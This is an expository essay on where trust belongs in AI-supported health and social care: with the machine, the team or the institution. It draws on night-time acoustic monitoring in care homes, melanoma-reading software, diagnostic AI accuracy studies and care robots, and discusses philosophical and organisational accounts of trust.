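# Trust in AI-supported work: the machine, the team or the institution

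## What it means to trust a machine, a team or an institution

Researchers in philosophy, psychology, engineering and health studies study trust in AI-supported work. This is the confidence that staff, patients and families have in work that people and AI systems do together, such as reading a scan, ranking patients by risk or monitoring residents at night. Much of the literature treats the AI system as the thing people trust. Other writers think trust belongs with the staff who use the system, the hospital or care provider that bought it, or the professions and regulators behind them. The disagreement affects what should be tested before a system goes into use and who should be held responsible when a patient is harmed.

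In a simple case, a sensor in a care home bedroom detects the sound of a resident getting out of bed at night and sends an alert to the nurse's handheld device. The nurse goes to the room and helps the resident back to bed. The next day the home explains the system to the resident's daughter and adds that staff now make fewer rounds, because the sensor will alert them. The daughter has to decide whether she is content with this, and so whom or what she trusts.

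Some care homes in England already work this way. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) describes a pilot in six homes on the south coast, where two thirds of the homes cut their scheduled night checks. NHS England explains how an earlier pilot with the same kind of device produced alerts. The software filters out background noise, builds a profile of the resident's activity from the sounds she makes, and classes new sounds as normal or abnormal for her. A separate records system then adds context from the day's notes and recommends an action.

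So "the machine" is two products. Besides these, the daughter might trust the nurse or the whole night shift. She might trust the organisation, meaning the home that chose the device, trained the staff and cut the rounds. Or she might trust an institution, the wider system of roles, rules and enforcement that includes nursing qualifications and inspection.

### Reliance, trust and distrust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whatever its motives. The expectation can fall well short of certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the philosopher Richard Holton's view that relying on an event only requires planning around the supposition that it will happen.

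Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more. The usual evidence is Annette Baier's observation that we feel betrayed, or at least let down, when trust fails, but only disappointed when mere reliance fails. A dishwasher's owner is disappointed when it stops mid-cycle, but she is betrayed when a friend who promised to help her move house stays in bed.

The betrayal test works for typical cases but is less reliable for unusual ones. People naturally say that they trust their own car and distrust the neighbour's old one, and *Trustworthy AI* objects that the test makes them all mistaken. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) suggests that we can feel betrayed even by objects, once they have become part of how we think and remember. The test is also less reliable for trust between people, since parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting misuse but hoping to encourage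 responsibility, seem to trust without much risk of betrayal. Whether a machine can be trusted at all is therefore still disputed, which Ferrario (2025) found "somewhat disheartening".

Philosophers also disagree about what the extra ingredient is. Baier thought it was an expectation of goodwill, Russell Hardin thought it was the other party's interest in keeping the relationship going, and Katherine Hawley thought it was a belief that the other party has a commitment to do the thing in question. The choice matters for the daughter, who may have no idea whether an agency nurse on a first shift feels any goodwill towards her mother, but can be fairly sure that the job carries a commitment to answer alerts.

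Trustworthiness, the quality of deserving trust, belongs to the nurse or the home. Trust is the daughter's attitude towards them, and either can exist without the other. A family that had a bad experience elsewhere may distrust a careful nurse, and a charming manager may win a family's trust with false records.

Distrusting a party means believing that it fails a commitment it has or ought to have, which goes beyond not relying on it. In an example from the University of St Andrews, people don't rely on a table to tell the time, but they don't distrust it either. If the daughter suspects that the nurse mutes the handset, she distrusts the nurse, even if she thinks the cause is carelessness rather than malice. She may also have to keep relying on a home she distrusts if no other home has a free bed.

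### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Management scholars wanted to use trust to explain behaviour at work, and later research has drawn most on the model in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which means having something to lose. The person who trusts accepts this because they expect the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

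The definition excludes cooperation and predictability, which can look like trust. An employee who does not trust a colleague may still cooperate because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. A boss who reliably punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that makes staff less willing to risk speaking up.

Three perceived qualities of the other party feed into trust:

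- Ability is skill within a particular domain. A good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the perception that the other party keeps to principles which the person who trusts finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues use the example of an employee choosing a mentor to distinguish ability, benevolence and integrity. A manager who knows the company thoroughly and keeps her word may still have no attachment to the employee, and might use a confessed mistake for the company's benefit. A kind manager who does not understand the company could damage the employee's career while trying to help. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. The model predicts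 that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from others, and that benevolence matters more as they get to know the other party. The daughter of a new care home resident is at the early stage, because she knows the home's reputation but has hardly seen how the nurse treats her mother.

The 1995 model assumes a party who seems to act with volition, so a bedroom sensor does not obviously fit it. Lee and See adapted the model for machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). Performance (what the automation does and how reliably) corresponds to ability. Process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) corresponds to integrity. Purpose (why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as they intended) corresponds to benevolence. Wong, Han and colleagues follow the adaptation into medicine in *From Trust in Automation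 to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) and warn that the two sets do not match exactly. The match is surely weakest for benevolence, because a sensor has no intentions toward the resident. When staff ask about its purpose, they are asking about the people who designed it and the home that installed it.

### Calibrated reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A nurse may trust the alerts but be too busy to answer them, or doubt them but rely on them anyway because the home has stopped doing rounds.

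They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of capability leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. (Lee and See call this shortfall "distrust", a different sense from the one above; "undertrust" is the clearer word.)

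Trust that matches a system's average reliability can still be wrong in particular situations. Suppose a sensor catches 95 in 100 falls beside the bed but only 40 in 100 in an en-suite bathroom with the fan running. A nurse whose confidence matches the overall rate will expect too much of the sensor in the bathroom and too little beside the bed. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it does not vary with the capability of a particular function at a particular moment. Calibrated reliance requires specificity because it means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

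Night staff who skip a round are relying on the absence of an alert to mean that residents are safe. A false alert sends the nurse down the corridor, and she discovers the error as soon as she opens the door. If the sensor misses a fall, a resident may be left on the floor, and the nurse finds out hours later or never learns that the sensor should have sent an alert. She will therefore learn much more on the job about false alarms than about misses. Even if she calibrates her trust well, she has little room to act on it where the home has cut the rounds, because her employer has already decided how far she will rely on the device.

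### From two people to an institution

Mayer and colleagues limited their model to one party who trusts and one who is trusted. They warned that writers who fail to name both tend to shift between levels of analysis. This causes mistakes because the reasons for trust depend on who or what is being trusted. Lee and See cite research in which trust in a supervisor depended on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on whether employees felt it supported them and treated them fairly.

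The daughter's trust in this nurse is trust between two people. Researchers who study teams use "team trust" to mean a state that the members share and direct at the team as a whole. The nurse, the care assistants and the on-call manager have it if they all expect the shift to cope with whatever happens. The daughter can trust the shift too, but she isn't a member of it, so a measure of the staff's team trust would not include hers.

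Trust in an organisation is less tied to particular people, so it can survive a nurse's resignation. *Organizational Trust* describes it as positive expectations about the intent and behaviour of many members, based on their roles and interdependencies as well as on experience of them. Trust in an institution may not require personal acquaintance at all. Lee and See note that the education and regulation behind an engineer's role lead people to trust engineers they have never met. *Public Trust* (2013) allows for trust both in the institution itself and in an individual acting in an institutional role.

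Trust in a team or an institution raises the same puzzle as trust in a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in groups, institutions or robots only if it shares important features with trust between people. If trust requires goodwill, in the sense of warm feeling, a care company is little different from a dishwasher, although a company can at least make commitments and answer for them.

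### How research on healthcare AI uses the word

Writers on healthcare AI use "trust" in most of these senses. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reviews work published between 2015 and January 2025. The team searched six databases, screened 1,253 publications and kept 82 that engaged with the concept of trust. They sorted the 82 by the conception of trust in each. The groups overlap, so the counts add up to more than 82.

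| What trust is | Publications |
|---|---|
| A list of properties of the system and its setting, such as explainability, transparency and validation | 30 |
| An attitude: the user's willingness to trust | 19 |
| A product of social and institutional relations | 15 |
| A belief or confidence in the system | 12 |
| A mechanism for acting under vulnerability and uncertainty | 11 |
| One side of a pair, such as reason against feeling or trust against reliability | 7 |

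Piehl and colleagues also divide the 82 more crudely, into 66 that leave out the social and organisational system around the AI and 16 that treat trust as relational and changing. They object to the checklist approach because clinicians may still hold back from a system that satisfies every principle on the list. For instance, a model may be explainable to an engineer but make no sense in clinical reasoning. They also object to the idea of calibrating trust, because it assumes that somebody decides how much trust is right. They deny that trustworthiness is a stable property independent of the people who assess it.

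The objection to calibration seems half right. The number of bathroom falls a sensor misses does not depend on what anyone thinks of the sensor. But somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable and whether a test should include the time staff take to arrive, and papers on calibration often leave that person out.

The counts show which view of trust researchers tend to use, but they don't establish which view is correct. They also leave out people like the daughter, because Piehl and colleagues restricted the review to work on professionals and excluded patients and the public. They also excluded papers solely about trust between humans, which they acknowledge may have lowered the number of relational accounts. Distrust comes up in 17 of the publications, mostly in passing.

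### Four questions

Much of the confusion comes from running together four questions that can be asked of any case:

1. What do people in fact trust?
2. What can deserve trust?
3. What determines the outcome?
4. Where should tests and duties fall?

Interviews, surveys and observation can show what people trust. Deciding what can deserve trust takes an argument about what trust requires. Finding out what determines the outcome takes trials or careful comparisons. Deciding where tests and duties should fall is a practical judgement that depends partly on who has the power to put things right. The answer to each of these four questions may be different, whether the machine, the team or the institution.

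The evidence on night monitoring suggests that they often will not. In the six homes that BCP Council describes, falls dropped by 49.2% and ambulance callouts by 63.7% after installation. In the earlier pilot, which covered three homes with 90 beds, night-time falls dropped by 55%. Both results compare the same homes before and after, so they don't show how much of the change came from the device and how much from the new routines and attention that came with it. NHS England reports that the hardest part of the earlier pilot was getting staff to move from checking in person to trusting the technology, and that this took continuing support.

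Studies of simpler alarms are less encouraging. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* cites a randomised trial that found no significant difference in falls between hospital units with bed alarms and those without. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* cites meta-analyses and a later trial with similar results. These findings do not refute the pilots, because bed alarms are cruder devices and hospitals differ from care homes. But they are consistent with the idea that an alert prevents a fall only if somebody arrives in time.

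If that is so, the daughter may trust the nurse, whose face she knows, while her mother's safety depends largely on how many staff the home puts on the night shift. By the betrayal test, the nurse can deserve trust and the sensor cannot, but the nurse does not decide how many staff work at night. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats trust in an AI tool as a metaphor for trust in the people who design or use it, because those people are accountable. Belfer Center's *AI and Trust* argues that governments should regulate the organisations that control and use AI, rather than the AI itself. Both positions address who can deserve trust or bear duties, not how many residents will fall.

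Testing the parts separately may not be enough for that. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, report a review in which combinations of humans and AI did better on average than humans alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Decision-making tasks showed losses. A good nurse and an accurate sensor can evidently work poorly together, so a home has to test them together to find out whether they do, regardless of what the daughter trusts.

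## Diagnostic software: can the machine itself be trusted?

A man shows his family doctor a mole on his back that he thinks has grown. The doctor looks at it through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with a light, and runs the image through software that marks areas of skin by their risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The software rates the mole as low risk. They now have to decide whether she should send him to have it removed anyway and whether he should feel reassured.

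The case for treating the machine as the object of trust is stronger here than it was in the care home. A bedroom sensor directs a nurse to a room, and she can see what has happened once she opens the door. The doctor can't tell by looking whether the mole is cancer, and a laboratory could test the tissue only if somebody removed it. The software therefore takes over part of her judgement, and a wrong result could delay the man's treatment by months.

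### Hatherley's case against trusting AI

*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that a person can rely on diagnostic software but cannot trust it, because trust requires more than reliance. Suppose Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month. He relies on her doing so again when he plans his burglary, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her.

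On many accounts, including Baier's and Hardin's, trusting someone means relying on them to act from a particular motive. A doctor can have such a motive, but software has none. Hardin said he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests.

Other accounts define trust by obligation instead of motive. To trust someone is to think that they will do something and that they ought to. Hatherley replies that only a party we can blame can have an obligation. If the software misses a melanoma and the man dies, it makes no sense to blame the software. People would blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital. On either kind of account, people can rely on the software, as they rely on the sun to rise, but they cannot trust it. Hatherley concludes that the European Union's phrase "trustworthy AI" is a conceptual mistake and that "reliable AI" would be better.

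The last step in the argument is that doctors would have to defer to software that beats them at diagnosis, prognosis and choice of treatment, because overruling a more accurate source would bring back the errors it was meant to prevent. When a doctor uses an instrument such as a stethoscope, patients can still trust the doctor who interprets it, but here the man's diagnosis would depend on the software, which he can't trust. Hatherley thinks this would be a loss in itself and could also do practical harm, since patients who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal sensitive information and keep to treatment.

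This last step matters most in practice. Nickel (2022) points out in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* that Hatherley's overall argument hardly depends on whether we can trust AI, because the doctor loses her authority as soon as the software becomes more reliable than she is.

The claim that nobody can trust a machine rules out the software as an object of trust, but not the doctor, her practice, the manufacturer or the regulator. Hatherley discusses only trust between persons and sets aside trust in hospitals and in medicine as a whole, so the argument gives no reason to focus on trust in the doctor rather than trust in the institution behind her.

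### Mainz, Starke and Nickel

One of Mainz's three objections to Hatherley in *Medical AI* is that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy. This is a modest claim, since philosophers disagree widely about what trust adds to reliance. Hatherley could reply that any account on which software can be trustworthy describes only reliance.

Mainz also argues that the question doesn't matter much, because we mostly care whether medical AI is reliable. This seems right about reading the mole. A patient choosing between a kind doctor who misses one melanoma in five and software that misses one in twenty has good reason to choose the software. The argument seems less right about the whole visit, because the patient also needs somebody to notice a second mole he didn't mention and to chase the referral if the hospital loses it. The software's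 accuracy figures don't cover those tasks, and the doctor's motives plausibly affect whether they get done.

Finally, Mainz denies that trust itself creates moral obligations. If a stranger on a train silently trusts the doctor to watch his bag, she doesn't acquire a duty to watch it. Hatherley partly concedes this with the example of someone who trusts a dermatologist friend to take out their wisdom teeth. The doctor's duty to the man with the mole more plausibly comes from her job and from having taken him on as a patient. This doesn't show that the software can be trusted, since it has no job and can't owe anybody anything. But if duties come from roles, a manufacturer or a hospital has them whether or not any patient has thought of trusting it.

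Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional machines*, address the claim about motives by arguing that AI systems carry "technically mediated intentions". They conclude that we can sensibly trust a system's intentions as well as its reliability and competence. For example, the developers of the mole-reading software had to choose how suspicious a mole must look before the program flags it. A low threshold catches more melanomas but sends more people for surgery they don't need. Doctors who use the program years later still rely on that choice, and so on what the developers wanted for patients when they made it.

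In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) class this among the accounts that credit AI with a minimal kind of agency and with commitments. The claim about commitments is harder to accept than the one about intentions. If the man learned that somebody had raised the threshold to save money on surgery, he would resent that person, and resenting the program as well would add nothing. Starke and colleagues make a good case that intentions matter when we judge software, but those intentions still seem to belong to people.

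Nickel's account fits this division better. Nickel is responding to Ferrario and colleagues, who hold that a doctor trusts an AI system when, after enough trials, she relies on it without further checks. Nickel objects that on this view she has only herself to blame if she was wrong to stop checking. Yet the developers invited her to rely on their product, and this seems to commit them to something.

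For Nickel, the doctor trusts the software when she gives it discretionary authority, meaning authority over a question that no rule settles in advance. Whether to remove a doubtful mole is such a question. If she used to answer it from experience and now answers it largely from a risk score, she has given the software some of her discretion. This counts as trust only if she does it because she expects the software to perform and thinks it should, given its purpose, rather than because the clinic has nothing else.

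The obligation then concerns the software but falls on the people who designed it and put it to use, and she trusts them through it. She has never met them, but Nickel thinks she can still trust them, just as someone in quarantine can come to trust whoever delivers the parcels without seeing them. Nickel's reply is probably the strongest because it keeps both the ordinary way of talking about trust in AI and Hatherley's point about blame.

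These positions affect what someone has to prove to argue that trust belongs with the team or the hospital rather than the machine. If Hatherley is right, trust has to be placed in people or organisations, because the machine is ruled out. If Starke and colleagues are right, or if people can trust robots in some respects, as some writers on care robots hold, the argument needs a separate reason. For example, the team might have more effect on what happens to patients, or the hospital might be better placed to prevent mistakes. Either claim would need evidence about care, because a definition of trust cannot establish it.

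### Reliable without being understood

None of this helps the doctor find out whether the software works well. Transparency, which means showing her how the program reached its result, is a popular answer but often impossible with deep learning. Even the developers cannot follow the steps in a way that is meaningful to a doctor.

Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an alternative called computational reliabilism. It adapts a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that usually leads to true beliefs. Someone who reads 39 degrees on a thermometer is justified in believing that she has a fever, even if she doesn't know how thermometers work. Similarly, the doctor is justified in believing that the mole is low risk if the software usually classifies such moles correctly. She can't observe reliability directly, so she has to judge it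 by indicators. Durán and Pozzi list the system's technical robustness, its fit with accepted scientific practice in computing, and the social process by which scientists come to accept results.

In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to clinical practice. They agree with Hatherley that nobody can trust the AI itself, but hold that its use can be trustworthy if somebody can dependably assess its reliability. This means checking whether the model was built correctly and matches real data (verification and validation), whether it works on data beyond its training set (robustness), and whether it has given reliable results in the past (implementation history). They examine whether a doctor could make each of these checks in three scenarios.

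| Scenario | Verification and validation | Robustness | Implementation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma detection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease | Partly, and only in retrospect | Yes | Yes |
| Psychotherapy chatbot | No | No | Only whether its answers are plausible |

In the melanoma scenario, the doctor can see which features of the mole's structure and border led to the result, compare them with what she sees, and still make the decision herself. Buhr and colleagues think using such a system may even increase the patient's trust in her.

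The Alzheimer's scenario starts with software that looks for signs of the disease in brain scans, and adds an imagined function that predicts how the disease will progress. If the program predicts that a patient will need full-time care in four years, the doctor has to wait four years to learn whether the prediction was right. She also can't explain how the program reached it.

The chatbot is even harder for her to check, because once she recommends it to a patient already in treatment, it works largely without her. Psychotherapy takes time and differs from person to person, so one good reply is little evidence that the chatbot helps, and success with one patient does not predict success with another.

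Buhr and colleagues describe a "reliability gap" in which neither doctor nor patient can verify the chatbot, so the patient relies on the doctor's word and the doctor relies on whoever tested and approved it. The patient is likely to think less of the doctor if the chatbot does badly, and may come to prefer the chatbot to the doctor if it does very well. They worry that this asks too much of doctors, who are rarely experts in AI.

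The chatbot's single partial pass looks too generous. Plausible answers are much weaker evidence of reliability than a record of past results, because bad advice can be plausible too.

The melanoma scenario may have a gap as well, because misses are harder to notice than false alarms, as they were with the bedroom sensor. The laboratory corrects a false alarm within weeks, but another doctor may find a missed melanoma a year later. Suppose the software misses one melanoma in twenty and a family doctor sees two melanomas a year. On average, the software will miss one of her patients' melanomas every ten years, and she may never hear of it. So she can't tell from her own experience whether the miss rate is one in twenty or one in five. Finding out means matching low-risk results from many practices with later cancer diagnoses, and only a manufacturer, a large hospital or a health service has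 the records to do that. In practice, then, judging a machine by computational reliabilism requires an organisation to collect the evidence.

### When the software is better than the doctor

Buhr and colleagues describe the doctor as a proxy whom the patient trusts and who vouches for the software. Many people would say that the patient is therefore really trusting the doctor. This view is most convincing if the doctor can tell when the software is wrong.

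In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The system started from a patient's first complaint, asked questions, ordered tests and settled on a diagnosis. Generalist physicians worked through the same cases and could look things up. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for the physicians. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

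These figures limit how much a doctor's second opinion can add. On the hard cases, the physician compares best with the system if both were right as rarely as the percentages allow, which is on 19.3% of cases. Only the system would then have been right on 63.9% of cases, and only the physician on 16.8%. So even under the assumption most favourable to the physician, the system was right in 79% of the hard cases that only one of them got right. The same calculation gives 73% for the emergency cases. A generalist who overrules the system whenever she disagrees will usually make things worse, unless she can recognise the minority of cases in which she knows better.

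Critics could more easily dismiss an earlier version of this result. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system had solved up to 85% of the journal's cases. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the 21 physicians in the comparison had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The 2026 study gave physicians their reference materials, and they still did far worse than the system. But they worked alone. Specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard, and *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* (UA.News) notes that the comparison included neither. The study therefore supports deferring to the system over a generalist working alone, roughly as a family doctor does, but it doesn't show how a hospital team would have done.

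The cases were also written records. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the emergency set included only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and that a program could make up an answer where the file had none. But the advantage does not depend on that set-up. TechSpot's *A Harvard study shows AI model can outperform physicians* describes a separate study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which an OpenAI model working from real emergency records did better than two experienced physicians who had the same information.

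Neither study measured whether patients got better, or how accurate a doctor would be with the software's answer in front of her.

Hatherley's condition, that the software be more accurate than the doctor, has therefore been met in at least one important comparison, and the doctor's own accuracy can no longer be the patient's reason for believing the diagnosis. But she hasn't necessarily lost his trust. A family doctor who sends a patient to a cardiologist is deferring to someone who knows more, and patients don't usually think less of her for it. If trust depends on her commitment to act in his interest, using the more accurate source is a way of keeping that commitment. Hatherley could reply that the patient can trust the cardiologist but can't trust software. That seems correct, but it shows only that the doctor, or whoever chose the software, has to answer for the diagnosis, not that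 she makes it accurate.

People may not base their trust on accuracy or argument. Buhr and colleagues cite an online study in which participants, given descriptions of medical situations, trusted a human doctor more than either a doctor working with AI or an AI system alone. On cases like Microsoft's, patients with that preference would place more trust in the less accurate party.

Diagnostic software is also less stable than a doctor. Inc. Russia reports that on the hard cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on its own and about four points more inside Microsoft's MAI-DxO system. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 72% on its own but almost 87% inside MAI-DxO. A hospital that replaced one model with the next could therefore gain or lose accuracy depending on the rest of the set-up, and the track record it had built up would be for a product it no longer used.

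### Deciding about one mole

Even if the doctor accepts Nickel's view that she trusts the developers through the software, she can't decide about the mole by thinking about the developers. Nickel grants this, since the output the doctor accepts comes from the application, which can be good or bad whether or not its developers are good.

Nickel gives four questions she should ask about it. The first is what question she is handing over, which here is whether this patch of skin looks like melanoma, a narrower question than whether this man should have surgery. The second and third are whether there are good reasons for handing it over and whether she knows them. If the clinic's managers are quietly using the results to compare doctors' performance, Nickel would call her trust unsound, however accurate the readings. The fourth is whether she has limited the software's authority, since people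 tend to follow automated advice even when their own judgement should warn them off, and skills fade without practice.

She then needs the error rates. Suppose the software flags 90% of melanomas and rates 80% of harmless moles as low-risk. If the mole looked unremarkable and had a 2% chance of being melanoma beforehand, a low-risk result brings the chance down to about 1 in 400. If the mole had grown and bled, and the chance was 30%, the same result leaves it at about 1 in 20. She can calculate this without knowing whether the developers mean well, but she needs the error rates, which she can get only if somebody has tested the software on patients like hers and published the results. She estimates the starting probability herself, by examining the mole and asking the man about it. If he tells her that it bled last week, she has good reason to send him to have it removed, whatever the software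 showed.

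## Care robots: the proposal to trust the team

The doctor who used the mole-reading software still had to examine her patient herself. Social care involves even more work that a machine can't do. A resident who cannot stand needs help getting from her bed to a chair, and she may also need somebody to notice that being lifted frightens her.

Developers offer robots for some of this work, and supporters hope the robots will ease a worldwide shortage of care. Critics reply that a robot can't have the warm, human relationship with a resident that good care involves. Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, think we have to know whether care robots are trustworthy before we can decide whether it is acceptable to use them. Their answer depends on the kind of trust, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

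1. Trust in care has three levels: rational, motivational, and personal or intimate.
2. Robots can be trustworthy at the rational level and at a "thin" motivational level, but nobody can have an intimate relationship with one.
3. Some care, especially for highly dependent people, requires intimate trust, but other care does not.
4. Robots can therefore be useful in care, and we should judge them by asking whether the team of humans and robots deserves trust. Llorca Albareda and colleagues call this sociotechnical trust.

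The rational level is close to reliance. The motivational level adds an expectation about why the other party will do the task. A thin motive presumably requires less than goodwill, and it might be enough that somebody designed the robot to serve the resident's interests. This resembles the "technically mediated intentions" that Starke and colleagues find in diagnostic software. Intimate trust depends on a relationship between two particular people.

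Llorca Albareda and colleagues trace the critics' position to two misconceptions. Their model most clearly corrects the ideas that all trust in care is intimate and that the robot has to earn that trust alone. Correcting the first allows for robots that deliver laundry. Correcting the second matters more for a task such as lifting, where a resident needs physical help and human company at the same time.

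### One lift at three levels

Suppose Ruth has had a stroke and can't stand or turn over. Every morning a robot lifts her out of bed while Denise, a care worker, talks to her.

At the rational level, the robot has to hold Ruth's weight and stop if she slips. Denise has to fasten the sling and check that Ruth's foot isn't caught in the bed rail. The robot and Denise also have to coordinate their actions, because a lift that starts while Denise is still leaning across the bed is dangerous even if both are competent individually.

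The speed of the lift illustrates the motivational level. A slow lift is more comfortable for Ruth, while a fast one lets the home lift more residents before breakfast. Unlike the robot, the manufacturer and the home have views about this trade-off, and if they chose the speed for Ruth's comfort, the robot probably meets the thin version of this level. Denise can meet a fuller version because she may care whether Ruth is comfortable.

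Only Denise can meet the intimate level. Ruth is half dressed, can't move away, and panics when her feet leave the mattress. Denise has known her for two years and has learned that talking about her grandson's allotment helps.

If the home withdraws Denise, the robot can still lift Ruth, but nobody is left to meet the intimate level. The rational level is also weakened, because nobody will see a caught foot and the robot may not understand Ruth's slurred speech. More sensors might detect the foot, but they would not replace Denise's company. On this model, the arrangement would therefore be unacceptable for someone like Ruth even if the robot never dropped anyone.

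The standard is demanding for human staff too. An agency worker on a first shift can fasten the sling correctly and mean well, but has no relationship with Ruth. Many homes with no robots would fail to meet the standard on some mornings.

There is some evidence that people separate the levels roughly as the model does. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* reports that respondents generally thought robots could be useful in care, but were neutral or negative about whether they would trust a robot's advice and whether it could fully understand their emotional needs. The paper suggests that Portugal's tradition of family care may explain some of the resistance to robots in intimate tasks, so people elsewhere may differ in what they would trust a robot to do.

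The levels may be harder to separate in practice. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) distinguishes confidence that a robot works from confidence that it respects the person, but argues that the two are inseparable in a home. People will not welcome an accurate robot that they can't understand, and they will ignore a friendly one that keeps failing. Denise's reassurance would surely become less convincing if the lift jolted Ruth every morning.

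### Can intimate trust pass from Denise to the team?

Ruth's trust in Denise may not become trust in the team. *Can robots be trustworthy?* (2023) questions whether "trustworthiness" is the right concept for social robots, because a robot's constructed responsiveness can meet only limited ethical demands. A similar doubt applies to teams, because when Ruth is frightened, Denise responds to her, and the team responds only in the sense that Denise belongs to it.

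A defender could say that this is enough. A care team can offer intimacy because it has Denise, just as an orchestra can play a trumpet solo because it has a trumpeter.

But if the home replaces the robot with another of the same model, Ruth's relationship with Denise stays the same. If it replaces Denise with an equally well-trained colleague, Ruth can still expect a safe lift, but she loses the intimate trust she had with Denise. Safety, however, does depend on how the worker and the robot act together. The team is therefore a good object of trust at the rational level, which robots can already meet, but a weak one at the intimate level, the level the team was meant to address.

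Ruth might also come to trust the robot itself, particularly if it talks. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) argues that people can develop something like interpersonal trust in a machine that cannot be trustworthy, because they perceive and treat it as if it were. It concludes that we should not trust social robots, at least for now, because they could do harm and it might be unclear who is responsible for putting it right. The team proposal shows where Ruth's trust would be well placed, but it doesn't remove this danger, because a lonely resident may still confide in the robot.

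### The person or organisation behind the robot

Ruth chose neither the robot nor the staff rota. In *The Social Triad Model*, Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) object that research on trust in robots usually considers only the user and the robot, and leaves out the party that makes such choices. They add this party, which they call the deployer. The deployer is the person or organisation that the user sees as responsible for the robot, whether or not the deployer programmed it.

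They claim that users can judge a robot's reliability by watching it work, but that judgements about its benevolence may be judgements about the deployer. They point out that people filling in trust questionnaires sometimes tick "does not apply" for the more social items, explaining that the robot has no agency or is serving someone else. They also cite research in which people shifted blame from a robot to its owner, but not from a human to the human's manager. If the claim is right, trust at the motivational level in Ruth's case is mostly trust in the home.

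Cameron and colleagues developed the model partly from their attempt to run one experiment in three places. Participants had to guide a robot arm over narrow transparent tubes to pull out bolts with a magnetic tool. The arm had information about where the tubes were, but only the participant could see which ones held bolts.

At a university, staff and students volunteered readily. They saw little risk, since the task had nothing to do with their jobs or studies.

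The second site was a factory without a union. Workers there worried that the firm would use poor scores to choose whom to make redundant, and some volunteered hoping to keep their jobs. The researchers ran focus groups and design workshops with them and promised that the firm would see only combined results, not individual performance. Workers came to see the researchers rather than the firm as the deployer, and the study went ahead with the same robot and task.

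At the third site, an aerospace firm, the study never started. The union was already in dispute with management over automation. Staff dismissed the researchers' assurances that they were independent, and management did not think workshops were feasible.

The comparison shows that distrust of an employer can keep people away from a robot. It can't show how much that distrust lowers trust in the robot itself, because nobody at the third site used it and the sites differed in several other ways, including their experience with robots. Even at the second site, the workshops may have improved attitudes by making robots more familiar, regardless of who the workers thought was in charge. Cameron and colleagues say the model still needs formal testing.

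They also ran a two-hour workshop about care robots with 11 people aged 18 to 30, recruited from a university's list of volunteers. The participants built Lego models of a robot caring for someone and told a story about each model. They then rebuilt the models so that happy stories went wrong and uncomfortable ones improved.

In the first round, several participants imagined robots they could trust with private matters, because a robot would not judge them. One thought it would be easier to ask a robot than a person to keep a confidence. In the second round, the same participant realised that a manager could access everything the robot had learned about the staff. Staff could then trust the robot with a confidence only if they trusted whoever controlled it.

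Discussions of imaginary robots with eleven young volunteers can't show how common this worry is, and the volunteers were not care home residents or their carers. The reasoning is still sound. If Ruth tells a talking robot that she dislikes one of the night staff, the consequences depend on who can read the record.

One untested prediction of the model is that a robot's friendly behaviour could backfire. If Ruth's daughter thinks the home bought the robot to save on wages, she may see its recorded apology for a rough lift as manipulation by the home.

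### Team trust and staff cuts

Another workshop participant imagined robot nursing assistants complaining in the staff room that a nurse kept getting in their way by talking to patients. An efficiency-minded manager might think much the same of Denise, because her conversation can look optional if the robot does the lifting.

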